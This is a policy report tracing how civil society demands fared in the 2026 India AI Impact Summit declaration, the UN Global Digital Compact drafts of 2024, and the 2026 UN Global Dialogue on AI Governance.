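The government's AI programme, IndiaAI, invited nonprofits, think tanks, companies and others to host pre-summit events. It told them they could "play an active role in shaping the Summit's deliberations and outcomes".

The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as human rights groups and academics, launched Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) in 2025. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) describes the programme's aim as supporting under-represented groups before and during international meetings on AI. MAP-AI held meetings on four continents before the summit and later made submissions to the UN.

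One of these meetings, in Geneva on 8 December, was an official pre-summit event attended by government representatives, UN officials and campaigners from the Global South. *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) reports that participants did not think attendance was enough, because a country without computing power, research funding or technical infrastructure could not shape the rules to fit its own needs. Participants also complained that summit texts used the language of rights inconsistently, and saw a chance to tie the summits to existing standards such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

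MAP-AI's largest events took place in Delhi during summit week. On 16 February, academics and civil society groups met in private. The next day, companies, governments and international organisations joined them. About 500 people took part over the two days, with some 120 speakers and more than 21 sessions. They discussed subjects the main summit might otherwise have missed, such as privacy harms from AI models and how to treat AI safety as part of digital rights.

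The AI Now Institute took a more sceptical approach. A month before the summit, it launched a series of conversations called *Reframing Impact* with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and The Maybe. The opening essay asked whether campaigners should take part in the summit at all, because their fights with the AI industry were "most potent" at national or local level. It gave a qualified yes because the official themes let critics argue about what words like "democratisation" should mean. The planned guests included the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the writer Naomi Klein and the Indian campaigner Nikhil Dey. The series aimed to change the public argument, and the essay proposed no wording for the declaration.

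Groups from other regions brought their own demands. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* called for safety work on harms already common in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. It also called for developers to be accountable from the design of a system until well after its release. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, reported in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) that campaigners from the region wanted global mechanisms to make AI systems meet human rights standards. On 18 February, IT for Change and its partners gathered more than 40 organisations, mostly from the Global South, to define "non-negotiable structural baselines" for the whole AI supply chain.

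Much of this came too late for the declaration. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the European Commission was preparing to discuss the text in mid-January, and the wording was essentially final by 10 February, before the gatherings in Delhi. The December convening and the working groups' consultations took place early enough, but the clearest request from Geneva, for consistent language on rights, had no visible effect. On 8 February, the Press Information Bureau still defined the "people" principle as AI that "safeguards rights", but the draft that EU delegates received two days later does not contain the word "rights".

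### What the declaration commits governments to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text of the declaration. The table shows how the declaration treats the main subjects that governments and campaigners had raised.

| Subject | What governments wrote | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Access | They "recognize the importance" of affordable AI resources and "take note of" a voluntary charter | Mention |
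| Capacity | They "take note of" voluntary principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Mention |
| Sovereignty | They will foster "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" | A condition on cooperation |
| Safety | They recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures" | Mention of security only |
| Rights | Nothing | Absent |
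| Labour | They support training and AI literacy, with nothing on working conditions or unions | Mention of skills only |
| Environment | They "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient systems and cite voluntary principles | Mention |

The declaration comes closest to promising action where governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Research ICT Africa called the commitments "operationally thin" and pointed out that the declaration does not explain how countries short of infrastructure, computing power or money would get them.

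Derechos Digitales objected that governments had erased concerns about data centres altogether by praising energy-efficient AI. That is a little too strong, because the governments do recognise AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources. But they set no limit on those demands and do not ask companies to report them.

Some side documents went further, though fewer governments joined them. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes shared access to basic AI resources. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, counted 22 countries supporting it, while Singh and colleagues later counted 25 countries and organisations. The most developed document is the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, an open collection of tests, benchmarks and auditing tools. India will host a small secretariat, and a steering group will meet twice a year. By the standard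 used for the other cases, this is a mechanism, though a light one. CPPR gave the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that could use shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system is fair before buying it.

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, and to test models better in under-represented languages and cultures. The second promise addresses a complaint from the Global South, where many models work poorly in local languages. Neither promise deals with severe risk, which was the main subject of the company pledges in Seoul.

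### "Safe" becomes "secure", and "inclusion" becomes "access"

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the four summits' main declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Delhi text also omits the words "risk" and "harm". Even the Paris statement, which safety groups had rejected, mentioned one risk.

The wording changed while officials were preparing the summit. They named one working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". CeRAI's programme for Chennai includes a closed roundtable on an "AI Safety Commons", which had become the Trusted AI Commons by 10 February. Officials named another working group "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but its section is titled "Access for Social Empowerment".

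So the declaration dropped the language of the equity agenda as well as that of the safety agenda. It does not include the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", although Indian officials used both freely when they described the summit. Governments also did not repeat what they had written in Paris about market concentration, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection or social dialogue.

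The most likely explanation is that India wanted the United States to sign. The United States had reportedly refused to sign in Paris because of the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". At the Delhi summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem" (Davison, 2026, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). The United States also stayed out of the Trusted AI Commons, which Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain joined. No negotiator has confirmed this explanation, and India had its own reasons to prefer talk of opportunity. But it explains why wording on both safety and equity was missing better than a contest between the two does.

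Safety was still discussed during the summit week. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest edition of his scientific report in New Delhi. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), groups such as AI Safety Connect and The Future Society discussed how to test models whose abilities exceed what existing benchmarks can measure. The declaration contained nothing equivalent to these discussions.

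### How many signed

News reports give different totals, each correct on the day of the count. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as announcing 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, a total of 88. A copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 91 by the following Tuesday, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia is the latest addition.

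The United States and the rest of the G7 signed, as did China and Russia. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday with American and Chinese support, though most people had expected it on Friday. Britain signed even though the text is vaguer about global governance than the Paris text, which it had found too vague. The signatories include 12 African governments and 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which both signed in Paris.

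Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that the United States could still sign the declaration because it is voluntary and creates no international authority. If so, its broad support doesn't show that governments agreed on much.

### An open summit with one closed day

Officials wanted a large audience. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, Brookings put it at 300,000, and Davison estimated that 50,000 people had gone to the main venue. The figures may measure different things, such as total entries and daily visitors, but even the lowest is far above the roughly 1,000 participants in Paris.

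The organisers did not allow civil society groups to attend on 19 February, when Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Hickok, Mohan and their colleagues, who founded MAP-AI, argued that the government "granted" participation in Delhi and never negotiated it.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, another Brookings commentary (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), reported the same exclusion and less obvious ones. The summit's dates overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The only all-women panel, where Alondra Nelson of Bengio's advisory group raised these complaints, took place in a distant room in the last slot on the last day.

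Gupta's analysis of the 793 public events on the official agenda is the best evidence of who controlled the programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the events, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Chief executives had a round table and leaders had a plenary, but unions, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable platform. Gupta also searched the titles of high-level sessions for words like "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" and found them mostly absent. He called the word search rough, and because he published the day before the summit opened, his analysis covers the planned programme and not what people said at the sessions. People who attended gave similar accounts. Derechos Digitales described civil society as having "little space and scarce visibility" at the official event, and reported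 that military and surveillance systems were on show next to educational products in the exhibition hall.

The summit still widened participation more than its critics' harshest phrases suggest. Officials accredited civil society sessions and put some in the main programme, as Hickok and colleagues acknowledge. Nelson was glad that, for the first time, people did not need an invitation. Namya Mahajan, who co-founded an Indian education nonprofit, told Davison that the summit had moved "closer to the communities" that use AI most for development. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for lacking enforceable safety standards but credits the summit with putting African, Asian and Latin American countries "centre stage". Derechos Digitales, one of the sternest critics, thought the week had helped academics and campaigners from the Global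 South coordinate.

These sessions gave participants no way to influence the text. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions.

### Southern governments and Southern civil society

Commentators often describe the summit as a gain for "the Global South", a term that combines two groups with different aims. Southern governments, especially India, gained a good deal. India chose the theme, managed the negotiations and got the world's two leading AI powers to endorse a text about affordable access, the spread of AI and national sovereignty. It is harder to tell how much other Southern governments contributed, because the drafts do not show who proposed which line.

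Campaigners wanted wider access to AI, but the passages on access probably came from the Indian government itself. Saurabh Garg, who chaired the working group on AI resources, told the Carnegie Endowment that the group had drawn on India's digital public infrastructure, which includes state-backed systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payments network. The group produced the charter and MAITRI, a platform meant to give countries the basic components of AI so that each doesn't have to start from scratch.

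The same infrastructure worries many Indian activists. The AI Now Institute argued that automated welfare decisions had cut people off from benefits with little accountability, and that two American-owned services, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate India's "open" payments system. Research ICT Africa proposed different terms of access, under which local-language broadcasters and community archives would control the data used to train local models.

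The two sides also disagreed about the $200 billion to $250 billion of investment that companies announced around the summit. The Indian government considered it a success. The AI Now Institute saw a pattern in which Southern governments offer their populations to foreign companies as customers and sources of data. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) thought that the summit had continued this bargain.

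Gupta doubted that campaigners could hold India even to commitments it had promoted itself. During its G20 presidency in 2023, India had promoted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. It then enacted a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies. According to transparency activists, the law also "fundamentally weakened" the right to information. Gupta linked the sparse presence of Indian civil society at the summit to the shrinking space for human rights groups in the country.

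Governments can fairly reply that an elected government has a claim to speak for far more people than an NGO does, and that many Southern NGOs depend on Northern money. But governments and NGOs are not interchangeable, since the declaration contains nothing on the demands that only campaigners were making, for rights, limits on use and remedies for harm. Derechos Digitales did welcome the declaration's reference to sovereignty, because it leaves countries free to write stricter rules at home. It added that this freedom will be decisive where institutions can resist pressure from commercial interests, certain countries' national interests and arguments that treat AI as a security matter.

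### What groups want from Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Hickok and colleagues want it to fix the summit process first. No secretariat connects one summit to the next, nobody tracks whether governments and companies keep their promises, and there is no open procedure for choosing hosts, so civil society starts again each time, often at the last minute. Hickok and colleagues propose a standard way to collect and use outside contributions, and "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They suggest borrowing from the Internet Governance Forum, where these groups have worked together for two decades.

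They also fear that Southern participation will fall once the summit returns to Europe. Alanoca and Okolo made the most practical requests, asking Switzerland to choose dates that work for people from different regions, involve civil society in designing the agenda, and help participants with visas and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities.

By spring 2026, Switzerland had publicly promised to host the 2027 summit, but neither Brookings nor Hickok and colleagues reported a Swiss commitment on any of these points. The United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host in 2027 and host the 2028 summit, but Hickok and colleagues noted in March that nobody had confirmed this.

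## The Global Digital Compact, 2022 to 2024: following demands through successive drafts

The Global Digital Compact is easier to study than any summit declaration because it went through successive drafts. Civil society groups ended up with a text based on human rights law and a promise of two new AI bodies, but governments removed most of the first draft's specific safeguards against surveillance and internet shutdowns.

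### Who wrote it, and when outsiders could comment

The Compact is one of two annexes to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation that governments adopted in New York on 22 September 2024. The idea for the Compact goes back to a 2019 report by a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives, after subjects such as internet access, online safety and data.

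According to ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who drafted the text for member states, held more than a year of public consultations before circulating a first version. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, thought that engineers and other technical experts had been heard during this period. For example, the first draft left out a Digital Cooperation Forum run by governments. Some of the most effective lobbying may therefore have taken place before the first draft, so comparing drafts would not reveal it.

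After April 2024, outsiders had fewer chances to comment.

| Version | Date in 2024 | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | Read it and send comments |
| First revision | 15 May | Read it; the last open consultation before the summer was also in May |
| Second revision | 26 June | Read it |
| Third revision | 11 July | Nothing at first, as only states received it; comment on 22 August |
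| Fourth revision | 27 August | Read a leaked copy from 28 August |
| Final text | 22 September | Endorse it |

The facilitators sent the fourth revision to states only five days after the August consultation. Alexander (2024), an internet policy specialist, shared a leaked copy on a mailing list, where subscribers learned that states had until the next afternoon to object. The Manushya Foundation (2024), an Asian human rights group, concluded that governments were shaping the Compact "behind closed doors" and called it "a love letter to authoritarian control".

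Governments were divided too. More than ten states broke the silence procedure, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact, and African states persuaded the Assembly not to consider it.

### Human rights law as the basis

In the United Nations zero draft, governments based the Compact on "international law and international human rights law" and made this a principle for the whole text. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) praised the principle. Rights groups had wanted such a commitment for years, so from April they mainly had to defend it.

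They largely succeeded. In the first revision, negotiators added human rights to the title of the Compact's third objective and promised to apply human rights law "throughout the life cycle" of digital technologies. In the second, they changed "apply" to "uphold", a vaguer verb, but added a commitment to "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". The final text kept all of these changes.

A more practical proposal fared worse. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to propose a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service, which governments and companies could ask for guidance. In the first revision, states supported creating it within the UN human rights office. In the second, they only took note of what the office was already doing "within existing resources". The final text "acknowledges" that work and leaves it dependent on voluntary funding.

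Negotiators also narrowed the Compact's scope. The second revision named international humanitarian law, the law of war, as one of the Compact's foundations. The final version omits it and applies only "in the non-military domain". Anna Oosterlinck, who leads UN advocacy at Article 19, told the German media development organisation DW Akademie that the change was deliberate, because some states wanted more freedom in national security and warfare.

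The AI chapter does mention human rights, although Oosterlinck also said that it did not. In it, governments promise to manage AI "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law". They did weaken a related commitment. The April draft had them "adhere to" UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, but the September text had them only "taking into account" such frameworks.

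### Did campaigners rescue child protection?

The clearest claim of success involves the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) contains the transcript of a June 2025 panel. The moderator, Filippo Pierozzi, who works on implementing the Compact, said that its provisions on children were "very weak" at first and that advocacy by groups like 5Rights had strengthened them. Leanda Barrington-Leach, the charity's director, agreed that "at the beginning, there was not much" and credited a "huge mobilization of civil society".

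The published drafts only partly support this. The zero draft already mentions children in at least ten places. In it, governments promised to strengthen laws protecting "children and their rights online", adopt national child safety policies and monitor how platforms deal with sexual exploitation. They also wanted special channels for children to report abuse, and called on companies to assess how their products affect children's rights.

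The later changes went in both directions:

- In the first revision, negotiators cited the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the main treaty on the subject, but dropped the request for assessments specific to children's rights.
- In the second, they cited the Convention again, in the commitment on national safety policies, and promised to protect "the rights of the child in the digital space".
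- After the third, they specified that monitoring platforms includes looking for abuse material and grooming.

The Convention gives campaigners a firmer legal standard to cite, but the dropped assessments would have required companies to act. Barrington-Leach considers such a requirement essential because companies have "a very strong commercial incentive to ignore children's rights".

The additions could also have come from other sources. Barrington-Leach acknowledged that campaigners had "a head start", because a UN committee had already explained how the Convention applies online and the General Assembly had passed a resolution the previous year. The new wording on grooming closely matches an article title in the UN cybercrime convention, whose text negotiators had settled in August 2024, so diplomats probably copied it from there.

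Pierozzi and Barrington-Leach may have been thinking of a stage before the zero draft. If so, 5Rights and its allies could have won their main argument by April 2024. The child protection language was fairly strong in the zero draft, though, and became somewhat more precise in later drafts.

### Surveillance and internet shutdowns

Governments sometimes cut off the internet during protests or elections. Digital rights groups wanted the Compact to oppose this, and to limit surveillance.

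| Version | Internet shutdowns | Laws on surveillance and encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "Refrain"; any restrictions must respect "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination" | Consistent with international norms on privacy, free expression, due process, access to information and "effective recourse" |
| First revision | Unchanged | "in compliance with international law" |
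| Second and third revisions | Also covers "measures that target Internet access"; the four principles stay | Unchanged |
| Final text | "Refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access" | Unchanged |

The first United Nations revision removed the detail from the surveillance wording, and later drafts did not restore it. The shutdown wording stayed in until the closed talks. The DNS Research Federation's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) found that states had then replaced the four principles with a promise that restrictions would be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law". This would have made it easier for a government to defend a shutdown by citing its own laws.

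The final version omits the reference to national legislation but does not restore the four principles. Read literally, the remaining promise is strict because it has no exceptions, but rights groups still considered the result a loss. The principles give courts and campaigners a way to judge whether a particular restriction is lawful, and earlier UN resolutions had "condemned" shutdowns instead of asking states to refrain from them. Access Now complained that the subject had "diminished in later drafts" and that the text set no consequences for governments that ignored it.

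The technology industry also objected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called the weaker language on shutdowns and human rights "regrettable". Companies have practical reasons to care. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, pointed out that network operators can cite the pledge when a government tells them to disconnect people (Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*).

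### The joint brief of July 2024

On 19 July, 36 organisations and two individuals published Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). The organisations included Access Now, Article 19, the Center for Democracy & Technology and many groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. States had just broken the silence procedure on the third revision, and the signatories complained that it was the first revision the UN had not made public. They had evidently seen a copy, because they quoted it and cited its paragraphs by number.

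This made the brief more useful to negotiators than a general appeal like the open letter before Bletchley. The brief also came two months before adoption, so it meets the first criterion for influence. The signatories got only a little of what they wanted.

Their best result was on the wording for the stages of a technology's life. They objected that the third revision named different stages in different places, and asked governments to follow the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024. The final text includes that resolution's full list of eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". This matters because a commitment that covers only the "use" of a system may not apply to the people who design or sell it. The final text matches their request exactly, but every government had already accepted the wording in March, so a delegation could easily have proposed it without reading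 the brief.

The signatories also wanted the Compact to rely more on existing forums, and the follow-up section of the final version gives more prominence to the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society.

Most of their other requests failed. Governments did not promise to refrain from mass surveillance or to promote end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. They did not restore the reference to humanitarian law. They did not agree to stop using technologies incompatible with human rights, although the General Assembly had already called for this in another resolution. They also went ahead with plans for a new UN digital office, which the signatories feared would move decisions to New York, where many groups find it harder to take part than in Geneva.

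One of the signatories' complaints was mistaken. They said the third revision described the internet with a new and ambiguous term, "reliable", but both earlier revisions included it.

The brief did not mention shutdowns, presumably because the third revision still contained the four principles. States removed them within six weeks. No group could defend the clause in time because outsiders did not know which paragraphs states had reopened. According to the DNS Research Federation, when people on a mailing list asked, one government official said only that silence was broken on "most issues of importance to us".

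### Where the two AI bodies came from

In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The first recommendation in the body's final report was a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament quoted by Hendrix. The body also proposed a global network to build AI skills, as recorded in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)*.

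The panel probably reached the Compact mainly through the advisory body. The body's interim report, published in December 2023, listed assessing "the future directions and implications of AI" as the first task for any new institution, and governments used almost the same words in the Compact from the first revision onwards. The UN technology envoy's office released the report and also ran consultations on the Compact. The final report came out only days before governments adopted the Compact, too late to be the source of a panel that was already in the April draft. Academics and campaigners influenced the proposal to the extent that Guterres had appointed them to the body.

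Governments then changed both bodies repeatedly.

| Version | Scientific panel | Global dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Reports every six months, with "early warning" as necessary | Annual, with experts from civil society, academia, companies and governments |
| First revision | Reports on no fixed schedule; no early warning | An "International Contact Group" of government experts, meeting annually |
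| Second revision | Annual reports; balanced membership by region | An annual dialogue among member states, with "inputs" from others |
| Third revision | Assessments, but no required reports | "governments and all relevant stakeholders"; no longer annual |
| Final text | As before, with "Independent" added to its name | As before |

The dialogue is the best example of something civil society lost and partly regained. After the first revision, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) objected in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* that the contact group would "largely be a member-state affair". Two revisions later, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) included other stakeholders again. It is dated eight days before the joint brief, so the brief cannot have caused the change. Earlier complaints might have, but some governments and companies also favoured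 a broader dialogue, and nobody has said who proposed the change.

The promise of the two bodies counts as a mechanism by the standard used for the other cases. Its details were still undecided, and Oosterlinck worried that governments would keep others out. Governments negotiated the terms of both bodies from January 2025, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

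The third proposal to shrink was a Global Fund for AI, which governments planned in April with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. By September they had only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, had opposed a new AI fund because it thought basic digital equality should come first. The result suited APC, but the countries likely to be asked for money had a stronger reason to want it.

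### What safety-minded advisers achieved

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that advises diplomats, brought the safety agenda to the negotiations. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* recommended focusing on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses, and warned that nobody could yet reliably align them with human values. The institute chose this subject after holding three workshops and consulting other groups. After the zero draft came out, it wrote a seven-page response. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) recommended the response to readers of an online forum.

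The institute was early enough to influence the text, but the wording doesn't match its main request. Foundation models do not appear in the AI chapter of the zero draft, the first three revisions or the final text. The language closest to the safety agenda also became weaker. References to early warnings, government AI safety institutes and the AI safety summits disappeared from the chapter in the first revision, and one to "safety standards as well as risk management" disappeared in the third.

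The institute could more plausibly claim to have helped keep the scientific panel in the text, since private advice may stop diplomats from deleting something. But the advisory body is a better-documented source for the panel, and no negotiator has publicly credited the institute. A strong claim that the institute shaped the AI chapter would need that kind of evidence.

### A split verdict

Rights groups were most pleased with the principles. Oosterlinck said these contained "mostly the human rights language we have advocated for" and called this the biggest win. In CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, Peter Micek of Access Now described the emphasis on human rights as "a major victory". But just a month before adoption, IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) had criticised the "absence of a robust human rights scaffolding".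 These judgements are compatible because the principles are strong, but many of the commitments meant to put them into practice are vague.

Micek read some of those commitments generously. He welcomed the text for recognising the need for strong encryption and opposing unlawful surveillance, but governments had promised only that their laws on both would comply with international law. Access Now, 21 other organisations and two individuals were more critical in a joint statement, Article 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. They called the same passage vague and feared that governments might use the Compact to undermine standards they had already accepted.

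Both Micek and the joint statement criticised the process. Micek said it was "unclear how our submissions were captured in the final text". The signatories wrote that any support they might give to carrying out the Compact should not be taken as approval of how governments had negotiated it.

Complaints about large companies are harder to assess. APC objected to "the current privileging of big tech" and argued that addressing states and technology companies side by side would increase corporate influence at the UN. Rydzak counted ten calls on companies in the final text, most of them for useful steps such as carrying out human rights checks or giving researchers access to data. He was more suspicious of the invitation to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks", which sounded to him like self-regulation. Lauren Compere of the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management agreed that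 governments and civil society should lead that work.

The Compact is less favorable to large companies than APC's phrase suggests. Since the first revision, it has described the concentration of technology and market power as a problem that governments must tackle if everyone is to share fairly in the digital economy. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations contain nothing as strong. But governments did not commit to any particular action against this concentration, and the Compact sets no penalty for companies that ignore the ten calls.

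## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025 to 2026

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on its governance in the Global Digital Compact, and settled the terms of both in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Campaigners could send in proposals, speak in plenary and apply to co-chair a session. In September, the Dialogue's co-chairs listed the points on which they saw participants converging, but the list included little of what the main civil society coalitions had asked for.

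### What the resolution created

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel has 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, as Global Radar's *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025) explains, so they do not speak for their governments. Each year they assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and present their findings at the Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York.

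Governments make the final decision on who joins the Panel. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and draws up a list of 40, and the General Assembly appoints them. Researchers from nonprofits can apply, but no organisation has a reserved seat. By contrast, Bengio picks the writers of the International AI Safety Report himself.

Companies, academics, technical experts and civil society groups can speak and submit proposals at the Dialogue if they register, but two ambassadors run the meeting and write its summary. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) welcomed the role for outsiders, the commitment to human rights and the requirement to balance regions and genders. It also warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York would create cost and visa problems for people from the Global South, and that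 the new bodies lacked money and enforcement powers.

It is hard to credit campaigners with a particular clause, because the resolution's wording alone doesn't show who persuaded whom. Governments had already agreed in the Compact to include "all relevant stakeholders", so that was not a new gain. The resolution did restore a yearly dialogue and a yearly report from the scientists, both of which negotiators had cut from the Compact's drafts in 2024. These suit campaigners, who get a fixed date to work towards and fresh evidence to cite, but they also suit small states that have no AI institute of their own.

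### Six months of consultations

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. They consulted online, in person and in writing from January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026). In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab in India found that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs also asked what the Dialogue could add to existing forums and how it should work, which summit hosts had rarely done. But Aneja and Gupta could not tell how far anyone would act on the answers.

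Some of the early proposals were ambitious. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), published in January by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggested that the process produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" whose annexes would include a common framework for testing frontier models. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) called for a short agenda with three priorities: red lines for unacceptable uses of AI, standards for human oversight, and a duty to check for human rights risks at every stage of a system's life. It also asked for discussion between participants instead of set speeches.

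The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to recommend which practices to prohibit and to help implement the moratoria on high-risk systems that the UN human rights office had called for. In its May submission, the coalition argued for starting from "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks", much as the critics of Bletchley had.

The co-chairs settled on four themes:

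1. AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
2. Gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access to AI
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how to make different countries' rules compatible
4. Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The title of the first theme was lengthened during the consultations. The UN's draft had named only "societal, cultural and economic dimensions". The added words come directly from the resolution, so they don't show that any group asking for more attention to languages influenced the title. The UN ties every theme to a paragraph of the resolution, so governments had largely fixed the agenda before the consultations began.

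Aneja and Gupta objected to the order of the themes, which put opportunities and access ahead of safety and rights. They argued that this meant the organisers treated a shortage of AI as the main problem and did not ask who profits from its spread or whether it works in development projects.

### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, and sources disagree about its size. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 attendees, including more than 60 ministers, from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Both give these figures as attendance at the Dialogue itself, and neither explains how they were counted. The higher figures may include everyone who registered,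 or people who were in Geneva for the two other big digital conferences that week. The UN also reports 163 delegations, so CADE's account is the safer one.

Civil society had some prominent roles. The UN had invited governments and other participants to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the industry-founded nonprofit Partnership on AI, co-chaired the one on safety with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which had criticised the influence of big companies on the Compact, got a speaking slot in the closing plenary with ministers. Its speaker, Raman Jit Singh Chima, told them he felt "a bit uneasy". He said governments had not finished working out how to govern the internet and were now under pressure to "leapfrog" to AI (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*,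 2026).

After the Dialogue, five coalitions reported that governments had little direct contact with other participants and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. They asked the organisers to confirm speakers in advance and to stop changing panel formats less than two weeks before the event.

The scientific panel presented a preliminary report that its 40 members had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Bengio and his colleagues had narrowed their own report earlier that year, partly because the UN panel could take up broader questions. The panel did so to some extent. Aneja and Gupta found that the preliminary report covered the concentration of power in a few companies, the weak position of poorer countries, and harm to human rights and the environment. The panel also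 questioned whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products. Campaigners had been making these points for years and could now cite a UN scientific body in support.

But Aneja and Gupta thought the panel and the Dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they described. Military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions. Governments had limited the Compact to non-military uses, which may explain the absence of military AI but not of domestic surveillance.

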